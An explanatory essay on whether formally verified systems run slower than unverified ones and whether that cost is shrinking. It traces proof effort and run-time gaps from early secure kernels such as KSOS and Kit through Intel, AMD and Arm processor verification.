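# The performance cost of formally verified systems and whether it is shrinking

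## What a verified system is and how its cost is measured

Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematics to prove that a system meets a written specification in every case the proof's model covers, whereas a test checks only the inputs it runs. Engineers have applied it to operating systems, compilers, processors, cryptographic code and network servers. Since the 1970s, verified systems have had a reputation for running slowly, offering few features and costing a great deal to build. Whether they still deserve that reputation matters to anyone choosing an operating system for an aircraft. It also matters for guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals under which people would use an AI system only if it came with a checkable guarantee, relative to a model of the world, that it meets a safety specification.

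### A proof about three additions

The guide to Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, contains a function named octuple that doubles a whole number three times to multiply it by eight. The number is stored in eight bits, so it and every intermediate result must be between −128 and 127.

A specification is the precise statement of what a system must do. The specification for octuple has a precondition, which limits the input to numbers from −16 to 15, and a postcondition, which requires the output to equal eight times the input. Without the precondition, the tool reports an error, since an input of 100 would give 200 at the first doubling, which is too large. Limiting the input to between −64 and 63 fixes the first doubling but not the second. With −16 to 15, all three doublings work because the extreme results, −128 and 120, both fit. Callers must also meet the precondition, so a program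 that calls octuple with 20 fails verification before it runs.

The proof shows that every permitted input leads to the output the specification requires. Here Verus translates the code and specification into logical formulas, which a theorem prover, Z3, checks automatically. Octuple has only 32 permitted inputs, so a tester could try them all. A function of two 64-bit numbers can have 2¹²⁸ pairs of inputs, too many to test, but its proof may be just as short.

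Verifying a larger system usually requires somebody to supply the steps of the proof, often in a proof assistant. This is a program, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, for writing proofs and checking them mechanically. Its proof checker compares each step with fixed rules of logic. The check is the same whether a person, a search program or an AI model found the proof.

Octuple's postcondition fully determines the result, so the proof establishes functional correctness, meaning that the implementation does everything its specification requires and nothing it forbids. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, uses the term for a proof that every behaviour of a program's C code is one that its abstract specification allows. Weaker properties are easier to prove. A proof that octuple never overflows would be valid, but a function that always returned zero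 would also satisfy that property. The word "verified" therefore means little unless the reader knows which property was proved.

None of this runs when the program runs. Preconditions, postconditions and assertions are ghost code, which Verus erases before compilation, leaving the same three additions that an unverified octuple would contain. Other languages leave more of this erasure to the programmer. *Erasure and the Ghost Effect*, a chapter of the manual for the verification language F*, gives the example of a function that joins two lists whose types record their lengths. Unless the programmer marks the lengths as erasable, the compiled code adds them up at every step, even though the joined list does not depend on the sums.

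### What the proof leaves to trust

The trusted computing base is everything that has to be right for a proof to mean what it appears to mean. It is never empty, because a proof is about a formal model of a system and not the physical machine, as Murray and van Oorschot (2018) stress in *BP*. One of their examples is the row-hammer attack, in which a program changes memory cells that it never wrote to. A model in which only writes change memory is then wrong about the machine, though the proof about the model is still valid.

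The verified microkernel seL4 shows how long the list gets in practice. A kernel is the core of an operating system, and a microkernel contains only the few functions that must run with full hardware privilege. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs assume the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, some 1,200 lines of boot code, the hardware, any device that writes to memory directly, and the proof tools. On some processors the compiler is not on the list, because an automatic tool compares the compiled kernel with the C code. This method is called translation validation, and it checks each output of an unverified tool instead of proving the tool itself correct.

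Bugs do turn up in the trusted part. In early 2026 AI agents wrote a compression library, lean-zip, and proved in Lean that decompression exactly reverses compression. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on the library by another AI agent, using 105 million machine-generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime library, on which every compiled Lean program depends, and a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, about which nothing had been proved. The proof checker can also have bugs. In July 2026 Lean (2026) fixed one that let a maliciously constructed program get a false theorem past the checker. A second, independently written checker did not have that bug, though it had recently had a different one.

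Developers can make a verified system faster by enlarging its trusted base, the parts assumed to be correct without proof. For example, they can use hand-written assembly or an unverified optimising compiler, both of which produce fast code that the proof does not cover.

### Four sources of slowdown

If the proof adds no work at run time, any slowdown must come from what developers changed in the program, or left out of it, to make the proof possible.

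Developers may have simplified a system's design to make it easier to verify. A data structure that is easy to reason about is often not the fastest one, and some proofs hold only if users disable a feature. The proof that seL4 prevents information from leaking between partitions assumes that the kernel does not deliver device interrupts to applications, so drivers have to check their devices repeatedly for events. Murray and van Oorschot describe a case from cryptography, in which two cryptographers added a message to WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted network tunnels, so that they could analyse it with standard techniques. Anybody who relies on their proof has to send that message, whether or not it stops a real attack.

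A weaker compiler is another source of slowdown. A verified compiler, such as CompCert for C, needs a proof or a verified check for each optimisation it performs, which discourages aggressive ones. The slowdown is far larger when the program is written in the proof assistant's own language. Bergeron and Gorna (2026), in *From Rocq to Metal*, wrote eight pieces of firmware for devices such as hardware wallets in Rocq and compiled seven of them with CertiRocq, a largely verified compiler chain. The compiled programs executed between 4 and 68 times as many instructions as Rust code they had written by hand for the same jobs. In an unverified interpreter small enough for the chip's memory, the range over all eight was 34 to 1,849 times. Verified compilation does not account for all of this gap, because Rocq's language builds new data where Rust can update the old in place. Instruction counts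 also track time only roughly. But a team that wants a short path from proof to machine code may well have to accept some of the slowdown.

Run-time checks can also slow a program when they stay in because nobody has proved them unnecessary. Rust, Swift and Julia compare an array index with the array's length before each access, unless the compiler can show that the index is always in range. This check often adds almost no time. Davis, Pai and Palit (2026), in *Cross-Layer Characterization and AI-Assisted Diagnosis of C-to-Rust Performance*, compared 12 C programs with Rust versions, and in 8 of the 12 at least one Rust version came within 10% of C or beat it. Selection sort, however, took 2.95 times as long in Rust. The checks added comparisons to the loop and also prevented the compiler from applying other optimisations. Moving the redundant checks out of the loop reduced the ratio to 1.00.

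Compilers miss such cases because the proof needs facts from several places. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha, 2026) gives the example of a loop whose index is always below 48 and whose array always has 64 entries. One compiler analysis establishes the first fact and another the second, but the compiler never combines them, so it keeps the bounds check. In the matrix multiplication of Julia's standard library, such checks multiplied the running time by up to 4.15. A theorem prover that combined the facts proved checks unreachable, and deleting them made the program 3.78 times faster. These programs are not verified systems, but they show that this source of slowdown shrinks as proof gets stronger, and that a system with more proof could in principle run faster than one with less.

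Finally, developers may leave out optimisations or concurrency. Code that runs on several processor cores at once can interleave in an enormous number of ways, and a proof has to cover every one. seL4 has a multicore configuration, but *Performance comparison with non-L4 kernels*, a discussion on the project's forum, points out that the proofs do not apply to it. A user who wants the proof has to give up that configuration, and for a heavily parallel workload the resulting slowdown could exceed that from the other three sources combined.

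### Three measures of cost

The unverified system with which one compares a verified system is the baseline. The run-time gap is the extra time the verified system takes on a task, as a share of the baseline's time:

run-time gap = (verified time − baseline time) ÷ baseline time

The overhead is negative if the verified system is faster. It should be calculated as a percentage of the baseline. In *Systems Benchmarking Crimes*, Heiser, an operating-systems researcher and one of seL4's creators, gives the example of a task that slows from 60 to 80 seconds. The slowdown is 33%, and he regards dividing by 80 to get a more flattering 25% as dishonest.

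Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verified microkernel needs 220 processor cycles to pass a message between two isolated programs and the baseline needs 200, a gap of 10%. This operation, called inter-process communication (IPC), is the one people usually use to judge a microkernel's speed, because programs on a microkernel have to exchange messages for services that a larger kernel would provide internally. Suppose also that an application runs for 1,000 milliseconds on the baseline and spends 30 of them, or 3%, passing messages. On the verified kernel, the messages take 33 milliseconds and everything else takes as long as before, so the total is 1,003 milliseconds, a gap of 0.3%. Both percentages are correct, and a critic can quote the 10% while a supporter quotes the 0.3%, so a figure is of little use unless the reader knows which task was measured.

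Throughput, the amount of work finished per second, can instead understate the overhead. Heiser describes a network system whose throughput falls by 10% after a modification. If the processor was 60% busy before and is fully busy afterwards, the processor time per bit has risen by 85%. Throughput falls by much less because the processor had spare capacity to absorb most of the extra work.

Proof effort is the labour or money spent on specification and proof. Researchers report it in person-years, lines of proof per line of code, or dollars per line of code. Klein and colleagues put the cost of verifying seL4 at about five times that of good conventional engineering. Bergeron and Gorna's small firmware programs took between about 0.3 and 1.8 lines of proof per line of program and specification. The low end includes a proof that a PIN counter never rises without a verification attempt, and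 the high end includes a proof that a checksum routine computes exactly the polynomial in its definition. The ratio thus depends heavily on what one chooses to prove, and it doesn't reflect how long each line took to write.

The feature gap is the set of functions that the baseline has and the verified version lacks, such as multicore support. Summaries tend to omit it because it has no natural unit. It also distorts the run-time gap, because a system with fewer functions can easily run those functions faster.

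### The choice of baseline

Keep the invented microkernel at 220 cycles per message and change only the rival.

| Baseline | Its cycles per message | Run-time gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rival with optimisations switched off | 275 | −20% |
| Same rival, optimised | 200 | +10% |
| Same rival, optimised, some years later | 176 | +25% |
| Rival with many more features | 250 | −12% |

Nothing about the verified kernel differs from row to row, and yet it wins twice and loses twice.

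Every row has examples in practice. Researchers tune their own system carefully and run the competitor's with its default settings. Heiser recalls a published comparison with one of his own systems, which he suspected had been run wrongly, perhaps with the debugging option that the public release enabled by default. The age of the competing system matters just as much. The seL4 project initially aimed to lose no more than 10% against what seL4's *Performance* page calls "the fastest kernels at the time". Meeting that target does not show how seL4 compares with later kernels. The same page acknowledges that independent comparisons are scarce, so most published figures come from people with a stake in the result.

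Features are the hardest thing to keep equal in a comparison. In the forum discussion *Performance comparison with non-L4 kernels*, an engineer asked about a benchmark in which networking on seL4 did well against Linux. Another contributor replied that the benchmark mostly compared two pieces of networking software. The seL4 one was lean and single-threaded, while the Linux one had to serve many connections on many cores. The contributor who replied had once run identical voice software on both systems, on the same hardware, and guessed that seL4 could handle about four times the load. This comparison was fairer, but the contributor had optimised the software for seL4 and never measured the difference exactly.

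Measuring whether the gap is shrinking requires making the same comparison at two dates, with the same task, the same proved property, and the best available rival each time. Suppose the verified kernel goes from 220 cycles to 110 over fifteen years. If the rival goes from 200 to 100, the gap is still 10%, but if the rival reaches 88, the gap grows to 25%, even though the verified kernel is twice as fast as it was. Proof effort must be compared just as carefully, since a later project may report fewer lines of proof only because it proved less.

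## The first attempts, 1973 to 1993

The first customer for verified systems was the US military, which by the late 1960s wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The computers of the time could not isolate these users from one another. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer recalls that he and some colleagues wrote a program that took over the operating system of a time-sharing machine with no protected memory to make room for their own jobs. Hired attackers could get into every operating system then available, according to Ford Aerospace's *Secure Minicomputer Operating System (KSOS) Final Report* (1981). Military sites therefore ran secret work on a separate computer, or purged a shared one between sessions, which lost them hours every day.

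In 1972 a panel advising the US Air Force recommended a new idea, the security kernel. *The Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS)* (Perrine, 2002) describes it as a core that holds all the security features and nothing else, so that it is small enough to verify. Bell and LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation supplied the property to prove. A program may not read data classified above its own level, and it may not write to a file classified below that level, because it could then copy secrets to where uncleared people can read them. If a system starts in a secure state and every kernel call obeys both rules, it stays secure. This property is much weaker than functional correctness, because a kernel that refused every request would also satisfy it.

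### Five attempts at a secure system

SRI International, a Californian research institute, began work on the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) in 1973. The design had 17 layers instead of a security kernel, with the lowest six intended for new hardware. It controlled access through capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each grant one kind of access to one object. SRI specified the modules formally but completed only a few simple illustrative proofs, none of them of code. In the 2009 survey *Operating System Verification*, Klein found it unclear how much of PSOS had been implemented. Its designers maintained that PSOS refuted the belief that layered systems must be slow, but Klein points out that they argued this from the design and did not compare it with a conventional system.

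A team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) got further with Data Secure Unix, which ran on the PDP-11/45 minicomputer. They wrote three specifications of the kernel, each more abstract than the one below, and set out to prove that the Pascal code matched the lowest and that each specification matched the next. This technique is now called refinement. In Klein's example, the abstract specification allows any element of a set to be chosen, the next requires the smallest, and the code keeps a sorted list and takes the first entry. The team finished about 90% of the specifications and 20% of the code proofs in four to five person-years. They found significant security errors just by writing the specifications, but they called the code proofs painful and tedious and advised others to wait for better tools. The finished system was in some cases ten times slower than standard Unix.

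Ford Aerospace, a defence contractor, started the Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS) in 1977, with SRI as subcontractor. It was meant to be a product that would replace Unix on the larger PDP-11/70. A kernel enforced the security rules, and a separate program, the emulator, made it look like Unix to applications. SRI's tools generated about 1,800 candidate theorems from the specification of the kernel's interface. Each theorem compared the security level of a program with that of something it accessed. A theorem prover worked through them overnight and exposed several subtle flaws in a specification that people had already reviewed carefully. However, because the money ran out, Ford Aerospace verified only an earlier version of the specification, not the one for the system it delivered, and the only code proof covered a greatly simplified piece of the kernel.

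KSOS was meant to be no more than twice as slow as Unix, a run-time gap of 100%. Ford Aerospace put the result at about ten times as slow, a gap of 900%. This was an overall impression, because the project ended before the planned performance tests began. John Nagle, who wrote the KSOS file system, put it at about 25% of the speed of PWB/UNIX, a gap of 300%, in *Unix (In)Security*, a newsgroup post signed jbn (1985). Neither figure is tied to a specific task, and the two may not share a baseline.

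The contractor Logicon took over KSOS in 1981 and built guards on it, which are gateways that control what passes between military networks of different classification. Nagle wrote that by 1985 Logicon had dropped the emulator and kept only the kernel. A version for DEC's newer VAX computers was cancelled in September 1988, along with other defence security projects, shortly after the first user logged in.

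The System Development Corporation made KVM/370 by rebuilding IBM's VM/370 around a security kernel. VM/370 divides a mainframe into virtual machines, each running its own operating system. *KVM/370 in Retrospect* (Gold, Linde and Cudney, 1984) dates the research to 1976 and the implementation to 1978. The verification that Landwehr (1981) lists in *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security* covered the top-level specification, not the code. Early indications were that KVM/370 ran at about half the speed of unmodified VM/370. According to Nagle, its virtual machines could neither communicate nor share files. The builders were still developing it in 1984, and it never displaced VM/370.

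Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which made the VAX, began its own virtual-machine kernel in 1981. The VAX VMM security kernel aimed for A1, the top rating in the Orange Book, the Defense Department's evaluation standard. A1 meant "verified design", so it required proofs about a specification but not about the code. DEC's engineers reported that the kernel ran well enough for them to do much of their development on it. DEC cancelled the kernel in 1990, after outside sites had begun testing it, because the company expected too few sales, and apparently not because the kernel was slow.

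In 1981, Landwehr, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, tabulated ten completed attempts at secure systems. The five he rated fast enough for operational use had no formal specification or verification. The other five all had at least a partial formal specification. Three of those were demonstrations, one was never built, and he had no performance data for the last. The table is weak evidence that proof made systems slow, because research prototypes tend to be slow anyway and nobody had tuned these for daily work.

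### The objection that nobody would read the proofs

While these projects were under way, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked program verification itself in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only as colleagues read its proof, lecture on it, simplify it and use the theorem elsewhere, and that many published proofs fail along the way. A program proof, they said, would consist of thousands of lines of routine formulas about one program, too long and dull for anyone to read, so its mistakes would survive. They saw no reason for a programmer to be reassured if he fed a 300-line package to an automatic verifier and returned hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED".

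They also argued that success with textbook algorithms gave no reason to expect success with real systems, which differ from them in more than size. They added that a real system's specification would itself be long, arbitrary and full of special cases, so a proof would only move the doubt from the program to the specification.

The reply to the main argument is that a machine can check the proofs, so people don't have to read them. Klein accepts most of the premise. Proofs about large systems are long, detailed and repetitive, which he considers one of the worst combinations for human error. He expects large handwritten proofs to contain mistakes, so he has a machine check them. The KSOS project was already working this way around 1980. Its prover could recheck 1,800 theorems about once a day, whereas no committee would have reread them after each change to the specification.

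De Millo, Lipton and Perlis have turned out to be wrong on this point. In the AI-written library lean-zip, for example, the errors found were outside what had been proved. The social process they valued still exists, but people now apply it mostly to the proof checker. All Lean users rely on the same checker, so a repair like the one in July 2026 benefits every Lean proof. The argument from scale has also weakened, since seL4 and other systems in real use now have proofs that extend down to their code.

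The argument about specifications has held up much better. Ford Aerospace described a single KSOS kernel call in as many as seven ways, from structured English to code, and at the end of the project the descriptions of a module generally disagreed with one another. A proof that two descriptions match cannot show that either is what the customer wanted, so someone still has to read the specification to check.

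In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection, that a proof concerns a mathematical object and so can never guarantee anything about a physical machine. Klein calls Fetzer's article "ultimately pointless", because the same reasoning would rule out every science that models reality with mathematics. Fetzer is right that a proof concerns a mathematical object, but Klein's reply seems to answer the conclusion he draws from it.

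### Kit and the Computational Logic stack

Between 1987 and 1989, William Bevier reported the first kernel with a complete proof of its code. Kit, short for "kernel for isolated tasks", ran a fixed number of tasks on one processor, handled errors and input and output devices, and let tasks send each other messages one word long. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues, 2026), a translation of a 2012 survey, also names Kit as the first kernel whose program anyone had directly verified.

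Bevier described the system at three levels of detail, each as a machine that moves from state to state. In the most abstract description, tasks run side by side and communicate, with no mention of how they share a processor. The middle one adds scheduling and the queues for devices. The lowest describes the computer itself, with its memory, registers and program counter, running Kit's instructions one by one. Bevier used the Boyer–Moore theorem prover to prove that the lowest description correctly implements the most abstract one, so tasks sharing one processor behave as they do in the abstract description.

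Kit had only about 300 machine instructions, in 620 lines of assembly source. The Unix kernel that the KSOS designers had rejected as too big to specify had about 10,000 lines, roughly 16 times as many. The difference in function was even greater, since Kit had no files, no virtual memory, no shared memory and no way to start a new task. No one can calculate a run-time gap for Kit, because Bevier wrote it for an invented, though realistic, instruction set, and no other system did the same job.

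His colleagues at Computational Logic Inc. in Austin, Texas, used the same prover to join several verified components into a stack, which they published in 1989. The bottom layer was FM8502, a 32-bit processor described down to its logic gates. The next was an assembler for a language called Piton, followed by a compiler for Micro-Gypsy, a small subset of an existing programming language. Each layer ran on the machine described by the specification of the layer below. A proof about a Micro-Gypsy program therefore extended down to the gates, with no unverified compiler or assembler in between. PSOS's designers had planned to use its layers in a similar way but never did the proofs.

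Kit was not part of this chain because it was written for a different machine. FM8502 existed only as a description, but the company followed it with FM9001, which a chipmaker manufactured in the early 1990s, and moved Piton to the new processor. The stack showed that proofs could reach from a high-level program to hardware. It was far too small to replace anything people were using, so it could not show how much performance a verified system of ordinary size would lose.

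### The VIPER dispute

In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of Britain's Ministry of Defence, designed the VIPER microprocessor for uses in which a failure could kill people. The chip was sold commercially, and its buyers understood it to be verified. The designers kept it simple so that they could reason about it, and left out interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its current task to respond to a device. They described the chip at four levels, from the effect of each instruction down to the logic gates.

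Avra Cohn, at the University of Cambridge, used the proof assistant HOL to prove that the second level implemented the first. She then proved part of the step from the second to the third, a diagram of the chip's main blocks. Below that level, the laboratory relied on simulation and on systematic comparison of the circuits with their descriptions. These are respectable methods, but they did not prove that the gates implemented the instructions. Publicity for the chip nevertheless presented it as proved correct. Cohn warned in print that the word "verified" might convey very little, and two Computational Logic engineers who reviewed the work for NASA called the verification partial.

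Charter Technologies, a small firm that had licensed VIPER, sued the ministry in 1991 for allegedly misrepresenting the proof. The ministry contested the claim. Charter went into liquidation before the case was heard, so no court ruled on what a seller may call a proof. The two sides disagreed about how much of the design the theorems covered, a dispute that did not depend on anyone finding a fatal error in the chip. An outsider could hardly have judged the coverage from the sales material.

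### What people blamed for the slowness

Since proofs add no work at run time, the slowness came from how people had built these systems. The UCLA team blamed a Pascal compiler that did not optimise and slow switching between programs, and said that verification was not the cause. Verification did limit their choice of language, however, because the tool could not handle pointers, which let a program refer directly to a place in memory. They therefore wrote the kernel in a simplified Pascal without pointers.

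In KSOS, several such causes compounded one another. Ford Aerospace chose the language Modula largely because its simplicity suited proof. Modula had no pointers either, and it encouraged programmers to reach data through procedure calls, which made the kernel bulky. But the PDP-11 limited a program to 64 kilobytes of instructions. According to Nagle, the team had to remove all the speed optimisations to make the kernel fit. They could have used the memory-management hardware to hold a larger kernel, but rejected this because it might introduce security bugs. Choosing Modula for the sake of proof thus slowed the system far more on this computer than it would have on one with more memory. Nagle estimated that KSOS would have run at half the speed of Unix even without the memory limit, so he blamed the hardware for a factor of two in the fourfold slowdown he reported.

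Most of the rest of the slowdown came from the layers. Ford Aerospace estimated that the kernel alone took only about 1.5 times as long as Unix for equivalent functions, but many Unix calls needed work in both the emulator and the kernel. Landwehr wrote that no system with this arrangement had yet been efficient enough for operational use, and that the system closest to being useful ran its application directly on the kernel. The emulator's overhead was due partly to the limits of formal specification and proof, not only to security. The designers had split the system partly because they could not specify all of Unix, and even the smaller KSOS kernel, with 32 calls, had to go through the prover in five pieces. Security checks also took time, and KSOS was being compared with a Unix that programmers had been improving for years.

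The cause of KVM/370's slowdown is easier to narrow down. In *VM/370 security and performance*, Nagle, again as jbn (1985), put the ordinary penalty for running an operating system in a virtual machine at about 30%. Unmodified VM/370 already had that penalty, so the further halving of speed must have come from the security redesign or its immaturity. The builders of these systems never made second versions with the same security features but no compromises for proof, which would be needed to measure how much proof alone reduced performance.

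Nagle thought half speed would have been quite acceptable for many defence uses, where the alternative was a second computer or a daily purge. The labour was harder to accept than the slowness. UCLA's specifications and proofs took far more work than the coding, though less than design, implementation and debugging together, and four-fifths of the code proofs were still not done. In 1981 Landwehr advised developers that the verification tools were not ready for them and that they should rely on the best ordinary software engineering. *The Multics Kernel Design Project*, by Schroeder, Clark and Saltzer, described years of work simplifying Multics, a large time-sharing system, with encouraging effects on speed and size, but concluded only that verifiable kernels "may someday be feasible". After Kit, more than a decade passed before anyone made another serious attempt to verify the code of a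 larger operating system.

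## Processors since the Pentium division bug, 1994 to 2026

In October 1994 Professor Nicely, a number theorist, found that three computers with Intel's new Pentium processor gave the wrong value for 1/824633702441, while his older machines gave the right one. Intel's testers had seen the fault in May and thought it trivial, since only about one in 9 billion random divisions went wrong. At first the company replaced the chip only for customers who could persuade an engineer that they needed the accuracy. On 12 December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, and a week later Intel offered everybody a new chip. That offer cost Intel $475 million, according to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), an analysis of the chip's circuits.

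The Pentium divided by a method called SRT, a kind of long division in base 4 in which each digit of the quotient can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. If the chip picks a digit slightly too large, it can compensate with a negative digit at the next step, so it does not have to calculate each digit exactly. It looks the digit up in a table of 2,048 entries, using the leading bits of the divisor and of the current remainder. Five entries held 0 where they should have held 2, an error too big for later digits to correct. The designers had apparently made a mathematical mistake about where the region of 2s ended. Intel repaired the table by writing 2 into every unused entry, which made the pattern more regular and reduced the circuit from 112 rows to 74.

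Intel could not repair the chips it had already sold. The Pentium kept its microcode, the built-in programs that carry out complex instructions, in permanent memory. The Pentium Pro of 1995 could load small patches when the computer started, but most of a processor is wiring that nobody can change after manufacture. Harrison (2007), in *Floating-Point Verification*, lists the difficulty of patching among the reasons why hardware makers used proof widely, while software makers used it widely only in niches such as avionics. Hardware proofs are also easier to automate. Arithmetic had the further advantage of a standard, IEEE 754, which fixes the result of each basic operation almost completely. The specification for division fits in a sentence, although De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had warned that the specifications of real systems would be long and arbitrary. Kama and Kaivola (2021), two Intel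 engineers, date the company's focus on arithmetic proofs to the 1994 bug.

### Proving a circuit that already exists

Chip designers describe a processor in a language such as Verilog by specifying what each register will hold after the next clock tick. Software tools turn this description into logic gates. To verify a finished design, engineers translate the description into a logical model, state a property it should have, and run a tool that either proves the property or finds a case where it fails, in which case the designers fix the bug.

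The circuit that goes on sale is therefore the one the designers would have built anyway, with some bugs removed. Because the verified system is also the baseline, there is no gap in run time or features. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that engineers at Intel optimise their circuit descriptions so heavily that the code is often "almost wrong", and that verification often has little influence on the design. The drawbacks of this approach must lie in the proof effort or in the parts of the chip that nobody proves.

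Testing alone leaves most of a processor's behaviour unexplored. Before manufacture, Intel's simulation of the whole Core i7 ran at 2 or 3 clock cycles per second, while the chip ran at 2.66 billion. All the simulation on a large server farm amounted to no more than a few minutes of real use.

Symbolic simulation, Intel's main method, feeds variables into the circuit instead of 0s and 1s. For a circuit that adds two bits, a and b, the simulator derives formulas showing that the sum bit is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1, and that the carry bit is 1 when both are. One run covers all four possible inputs, and a tool can then compare the formulas with the specification. The formulas for a large circuit may not fit in the computer's memory. Engineers shrink them by marking irrelevant signals as unknown, or by splitting the problem into cases. For multiplication and division, they also have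 to break the calculation into stages and prove each one correct separately.

### AMD's division program

AMD's K5, a competitor to the Pentium, performed division with a 32-line microcode program. AMD wanted a proof that the program always rounded correctly, and worked with Computational Logic, the Texas company that had built the verified stack of the 1980s. Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann translated the microcode into a formal language, turned a handwritten proof into a series of assertions, and expanded these until the theorem prover ACL2, successor to the Boyer–Moore prover, verified them all (*A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program*, 1998).

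To divide p by d, the program looks up a rough estimate s of 1/d in a small table and improves it twice with a variant of the Newton–Raphson formula:

new s = s × (2 − s × d)

If s × d differs from 1 by e, then after this step it differs from 1 by e². With exact arithmetic, an estimate good to one part in 2⁸ would improve to one part in 2¹⁶ and then to one part in 2³². But the chip rounds its intermediate results, so the proof had to bound every rounding error, and it showed that the final estimate is wrong by less than one part in 2²⁸. The program uses this estimate to calculate four pieces of the quotient and adds them up. The theorem is that for any p and d in the chip's widest number format, with d not zero, the result is the exact value of p/d, rounded as the user asked.

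Much of the labour went into first formalising facts that engineers take for granted, which *AMD5k86 Floating-Point Division*, a summary by one of the provers, calls "floating-point folklore". The provers assumed, without proving it, that the chip's adder, multiplier and rounding circuit matched their descriptions, and proved the program correct on that basis. AMD checked special values such as infinity by exhaustive testing. When someone found that a description didn't quite match the hardware, Moore corrected it and reran the whole proof in about two hours. None of these corrections exposed a bug.

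Russinoff reports in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the AMD K5 Floating-Point* that AMD modified the K5's square-root microcode as a result of his analysis. AMD later used SRT, the division method in the flawed Pentium, for the integer divider of a processor code-named Llano. In *A Mechanically Verified Commercial SRT Divider*, Russinoff proved that divider correct from the algorithm down to the circuit description, without having to trust a layer of microcode in between.

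### Proof in place of testing at Intel

Intel's first large arithmetic proof, for the Pentium Pro, was a one-off research project. With the Pentium 4, the work moved into the product team, and with the Core 2 it spread to almost all the calculating circuits. For the Core i7, Intel made proof the main check on the execution cluster, the part of each core that does the calculations for more than 2,700 microinstructions. Engineers still ran simple tests early on, but they dropped coverage-driven testing, in which they list every interesting situation and try to trigger each one with random inputs.

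The proof work took about 20 person-years. A new Intel design typically took more than 500 engineers two to three years, so the proof work was at most about 2% of the total effort. Even at a high estimate of $500,000 per person-year, it would have cost $10 million, about a fiftieth of what the Pentium bug cost. The extra cost was smaller still, because conventional testing of the cluster would have needed a team nearly as large.

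This saving depends on proof replacing the tests. Kaivola and colleagues argue that adding proof to full testing looks like a poor investment, because testing finds most of the bugs first and only a very thorough proof will find the rest. Proving half of a component also saves little, because testers still have to exercise the proven half. They rely on testing the situations they listed to come across those they forgot.

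The first manufactured chips contained three bugs in the execution cluster, fewer than in any other cluster. Full-chip testing caught two more that the proofs had missed. Two of the five were missed because the engineers had not yet finished the relevant proofs, and the other three because the specifications were wrong. In one of those three, the circuit and the specification both reused material from an earlier project and both lacked the same intended change, so the proof tool found no mismatch between them.

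Speed and power saving did mean more work for the engineers. To prove the control logic, they had to find an invariant, a statement that is true when the chip starts and stays true after every clock tick. The Core i7's invariant had about 800 parts, largely because the chip saves power by stopping the clock in idle circuits. Intel kept this optimisation and wrote a longer proof, whereas builders of early verified kernels gave up optimisations to make their proofs manageable. Later projects could reuse much of the work. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Kama, 2021) describes full verification of execution engines as standard practice on virtually all Intel Core processors for two decades.

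Those proofs covered only the results of instructions, and a circuit can return the right result for every calculation and still leak its inputs. In 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that recover secrets from the traces left by instructions a processor starts and then abandons. Kama and Kaivola later adapted Intel's symbolic simulation to look for leaks in the execution cluster and found potential ones that were previously unknown.

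### Checking Arm processors against the manual

Intel concentrated on one component, while Arm wanted to check how instructions interact across a whole processor. Fast processors use a pipeline, in which several instructions are at different stages of execution at once. If one instruction needs a result that an earlier one has just calculated, the processor forwards the result directly instead of waiting for it to reach the registers. Programmers should never notice these shortcuts, but each one adds special cases. In one unreleased Arm design, an instruction could take its input from the wrong place if the previous instruction was conditional and its condition had failed. Triggering the bug took at least five suitably aligned instructions.

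*End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (Reid, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that caught the five-instruction bug. Arm applied the method to eight processors, from simple microcontrollers to designs that execute instructions out of order. A model checker, which explores the states a circuit can reach, starts with an empty pipeline and feeds in arbitrary instructions for a number of cycles, followed by the instruction under test, such as an addition. Extra code reads the programmer's registers out of the pipeline just before and just after the addition takes effect. The property checked is that the destination register now holds the sum of the two source registers. Because the checker can choose any preceding instructions, this one-line property also covers the forwarding logic. With about a dozen such properties, the checker found the bug in two minutes.

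Arm's larger architecture has 1,280 instruction encodings, described in more than 2,500 pages of its manual. Instead of writing all the properties to be checked by hand, Arm built a tool that translates the manual's formal descriptions of instructions into Verilog. Arm could reuse this work for every processor, so a typical one needed only about 2,500 lines of new code and the most complex needed 4,600. Reid reports in *Verifying against the official ARM specification* that comparing the processors with the specification exposed bugs in both.

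Reid and colleagues found that out-of-order processors, the fastest designs, are in one respect easier to check than simpler ones. They have a single place where instructions take effect in program order, and the checker can read the registers there. In simpler processors, several mechanisms share that job. Arm has also used formal verification on individual performance features. Agrawal describes finding bugs, some of them late in the project, in a new cache in the part of the processor that fetches instructions, in *Formal verification of Macro-op cache for Arm Cortex-A77, and its successor CPU*.

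Arm gave up a good deal of coverage to keep the labour low. Its bounded checks ruled out errors only in instruction sequences up to a certain length. To cover every length, the engineers would have needed invariants like Intel's. They left the floating-point and memory units to other techniques and did not verify the exception mechanism. They preferred automatic tools to theorem provers because they could buy more computers but could not hire enough proof experts.

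The restriction to bounded sequences may be easing. Ploix (2026), of the British chip developer lowRISC, presents a verification of CVA6-CHERI, a version of an open-source processor in which hardware limits the memory each pointer can reach. The verification extends Arm's method and is "fully convergent", which in this field normally means that the tool completes its proofs for sequences of any length. Nobody had to redesign the processor to make the proof possible, though cores like CVA6 are much simpler than those in laptops.

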